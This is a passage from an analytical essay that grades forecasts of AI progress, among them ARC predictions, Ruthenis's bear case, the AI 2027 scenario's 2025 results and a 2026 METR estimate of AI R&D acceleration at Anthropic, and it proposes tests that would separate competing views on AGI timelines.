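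Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also points out that people can have long timelines without expecting slower gains on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI. Epoch describes this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, and the company Mechanize. Still, forecasters who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher FrontierMath scores than those who expected it later, so a high score slightly favours their view.

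### Predictions about puzzles

In June 2024, LLMs were doing badly on the first ARC test and on disguised block-stacking puzzles. In *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax made five predictions, three of them about reaching 85 percent on ARC, the score needed to win the grand prize.

| Prediction | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs keep getting better at block-stacking and ARC as they scale | 75% | True, though reasoning training did much of the work |
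| LLMs on their own reach 85% on ARC before hybrids of LLMs and other software | 10% | Probably true |
| The next generation (GPT-5, Claude 4) reaches 85% with Python and a simple loop | 60% | Probably true |
| The generation after that (GPT-6, Claude 5) reaches 85% with the same help | 75% | True |
| Current designs, with tools, become able to do original AI research | 65% | Too vague to score |

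Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which belongs to the same generation as GPT-5, passed 85 percent. It couldn't win the prize because it was a closed model, and people could dispute whether it counts as an LLM on its own. The table also groups models into generations by name, whereas eggsyntax had defined a generation by a jump in computing power like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5 fell well short of that.

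If the first four predictions all count as true, their average squared error is 0.27, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Most of the error comes from the 10 percent prediction, where eggsyntax underestimated LLMs. But four predictions about closely related puzzles are too few to judge a forecaster. The fifth prediction matters most for timelines, but it has no deadline, and eggsyntax admitted that it couldn't really be turned into a test.

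Chollet made a riskier prediction. He and Mike Knoop, who launched the ARC Prize together, expected LLM-based approaches to stall far below 85 percent. This was a useful prediction because people who believed in scaling would have thought such a stall unlikely. The prediction turned out to be wrong. Chollet's criticism still fits LLMs without a reasoning stage, but his prediction covered all LLM-based approaches, including reasoning models.

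Looking back 18 months later, eggsyntax thought that the best-known sceptics had barely changed their minds.

### Ruthenis's other forecasts

Most of the other forecasts in *A Bear Case* are hard to score. Ruthenis expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. He expected much larger models, which companies might train by 2029, to bring "meaningless benchmark jumps" and nothing fundamental. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated, with very wide uncertainty, that by early 2026 no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. The models Ruthenis had in mind may therefore not have existed yet, even though OpenAI had used the name GPT-5. He could also dismiss almost any score as "meaningless".

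Ruthenis made a more testable claim about reinforcement learning, which he said would not meaningfully generalise beyond work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* partly supports him. Its author had expected models' time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. They turned out to be around 20 times as long, and could be over 100 times. On randomly selected tasks inside AI companies, horizons were a half to a third as long as on METR's. But models have also improved at the harder-to-check tasks, and Ruthenis didn't say how much improvement would be meaningful.

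He predicted that reports of AI systems making discoveries on their own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. That prediction has held up poorly in mathematics, where some of the recent results come with proofs a computer can check. He had allowed for this, writing that if mathematics were "solved", he wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and the rest of his predictions might be invalid. He never said what would count as solving it, so he and his critics can disagree about whether the exception now applies.

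Ruthenis also expected the evidence to rule out rival views by the end of 2025. That September, he still gave them about a 20 percent chance. His two main forecasts are unresolved. He predicted that LLMs will be no more than useful tools in the 2030s, and that someone will find a better approach between roughly 2030 and 2040.

### Grading AI 2027

The scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues is easier to grade because it makes many numerical predictions with dates. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project, which employs several of its authors, found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

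The individual results varied a lot. AI 2027 predicted that models would go from 72 to 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. Time horizons had grown at 104 percent of the pace in AI 2027's own model but at only 66 percent of the pace on its published graph, because the graph contained an error.

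The average depends on which predictions go into it. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, but seven of those are about computing power. The authors preferred to average by category, which gives 65 percent. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected that even that was too high, because the measures closest to real-world ability had fallen furthest behind the predictions. The pace for how much AI speeds up AI research was 17 percent. One of the scenario's authors replied that this figure was low mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025.

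In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the grade to between 70 and 90 percent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also removed some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so part of the rise may come from dropping a bad result. They conceded two clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as the scenario expected by mid-2026, and a survey of how much the public cares about AI had shown no progress.

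These grades count against anyone who expected AI to stall in 2025. They are weaker evidence that LLMs are general, because the early part of the scenario is mostly about better coding agents, more revenue and bigger data centres, which many sceptics also expected. The chapters that Benson-Tilsen would call impossible, where AI systems invent better ways to learn, are set in 2027.

Some optimists who made bolder predictions did much worse. *2025 in AI predictions* grades Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025 as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and none did. That miss is only weak evidence about the forecaster's accuracy, since well-calibrated 60 percent forecasts are wrong four times in ten.

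### The surprise of November 2026

In October Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its own rate of progress. A month later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

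In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put this result five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had assigned it a probability below 4 percent. Seeing a result that the model made so unlikely is a reason to doubt both the model and the measurement. Lifland and colleagues mostly doubted the model, and they now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

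The measurement deserves some doubt too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic saying the report "is missing too much". Even Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and is very worried by the findings, asked for far more and better evidence.

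In the same month, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data on real work at OpenAI point the other way. The length of task that OpenAI's models complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. The two findings concern different companies, but both could be true of the same one. Models could improve twice as fast at well-defined tasks while improving slowly at everything else, as a sceptic like Ruthenis would expect.

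A 1.7x speed-up also fits Benson-Tilsen's view that AI would at most double the pace of research. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that LLMs are just another software tool.

The end of 2027 should be more informative. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), by a sceptic of the scenario, predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" by then and that nothing particularly scary will have happened. A superhuman AI researcher would clearly refute the first claim, and people already disagree about the second after AI agents were behind several hacking incidents in 2026. But the absence of such a researcher might not refute Lifland and colleagues, because they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and several AI companies have called for one.

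### What to watch for

A good test would be an achievement that one position expects and another considers unlikely, and that companies can't easily prepare for. The table lists five candidates.

| Observation | LLMs are general enough | LLMs fall short and AGI is far off | A new method could come soon | Limited LLMs automate AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model learns an unfamiliar job over months without retraining | Likely within a few years | Very unlikely | Unlikely for an LLM, likely for its successor | Not needed at first, likely later |
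| Large gains where answers can't be checked | Likely, some time after coding | Unlikely | Unlikely for an LLM | Needed for research judgment, not for other work |
| Fast progress after compute growth slows around 2030 to 2032 | Possible, with better algorithms | Unlikely | Likely only if the new method has arrived | Likely |
| A small non-LLM system beats LLMs at economically important work | Surprising | Unlikely soon | Likely, perhaps with little warning | Possible, if AI helped to find it |
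| AI-led research produces a new method | Possible but unnecessary | Very unlikely | Possible, though people may find it first | Likely |

Learning a job is probably the best test of the five. An employer could give a model and a new employee the same unfamiliar work, using procedures unique to the firm, and compare how much each improves between the first month and the sixth. A model that starts well but never improves would fail. Nobody has published such a test, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a smaller one from July, EBR-bench, in which models play a complex board game repeatedly. The results suggest that they struggle to learn from experience.

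The second test is harder to run because measuring progress requires some way to judge the answers, but experts can rate work that no program can score. If their ratings rose as quickly as scores in mathematics and coding, sceptics would need a new explanation. Redwood Research describes a very large gap between tasks that are easy to check and other tasks, which currently favours the sceptics.

The small system would need to learn its skill by a general method. Conventional programs have beaten LLMs at chess and planning for years, but their designers built in the rules, so their success isn't evidence for a new method. A program that learned several different jobs, each from a few weeks of practice, would be strong evidence for Byrnes's position, even if an LLM knew far more facts.

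To judge the last row, we need to know clearly who had the idea. Researchers already use AI to write most of their code, so they will probably use it to develop the next method, whoever thinks of it. If a person chose the question and spotted the answer, Benson-Tilsen would have no reason to change his mind. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion as being that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

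Some tests would come too late to be useful. When a reader asked Ruthenis what would change his mind, he referred to a list of achievements. Another reader complained that using the list meant waiting until LLMs were already AGI, since it included mastering software development and making people unnecessary for decisions. A third defended the list, arguing that easier tests may prove nothing, because people once thought only a general intelligence could play chess well, and that there may be no clear sign of AGI until just before it arrives.

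### When compute growth slows

The writer gave LLMs until 2030 or 2032 to automate AI research because chip factories and training text should limit scaling by then. After that, on this account, scaling alone would take at least two decades to produce the gains it used to produce in a few years.

On Aschenbrenner's figures, computation and algorithms each add half an order of magnitude of effective compute a year. If growth in computation fell to 30 percent a year, computation would add only about 0.1 orders of magnitude, and the total would fall from 1.0 to about 0.6. The total could fall further, because researchers also need computation to test new algorithms. The AI Futures Project made a similar correction in its February grading. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the period from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth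 in computation and in the number of researchers moved this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A slowdown in AI progress around 2031 would therefore be poor evidence against LLMs, because people who believe in them would expect it too. Stronger evidence against them would be progress stopping while computation was still growing quickly. If progress stayed fast after growth in computation slowed, something else must have sped up, most likely the research itself.

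How much a forecaster should learn from reaching 2032 without AGI depends on what they expected. The absence of AGI by then would be strong evidence against the forecast by Lifland and colleagues. It would surprise Alexander much less, because he gives AGI a 50 percent chance by 2034. If governments or companies had deliberately held AI back, it would be only weak evidence against either forecast.

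### Evidence about an undiscovered method

Companies release new LLMs every few months and outsiders test them within days, so evidence about whether LLMs are general arrives all the time, even if much of it would be about equally likely under either position. But there are no test results for a method that nobody has found, and whoever finds one may keep it secret, as Safe Superintelligence has done with its research so far.

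The lack of a new transformer-sized advance is very weak evidence for the sceptic. Alexander's version of Lindy's law gives such an advance a 10 percent chance of arriving in the next year. Suppose a sceptic thinks the chance is 2 percent every year. A year without an advance then has a 90 percent chance on Alexander's view and 98 percent on the sceptic's, so it barely favours the sceptic. Five such years in a row have a 64 percent chance on Alexander's view and about 90 percent on the sceptic's. Someone who began at even odds would then think the sceptic 58 percent likely to be right.

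Partial signs might come first, such as a small system that learns one game or one simple job with very little practice. But many ideas work on a small scale and fail on a larger one, and it would be hard to tell which one will keep working. Forecasters who follow AI news will mostly hear about LLMs, and they may lengthen or shorten their whole forecast in response. This news should change their estimate of whether LLMs are enough. But it gives them little reason to change how soon they expect a better approach, unless it also shows how hard AGI is to build or how much AI can help find that approach.
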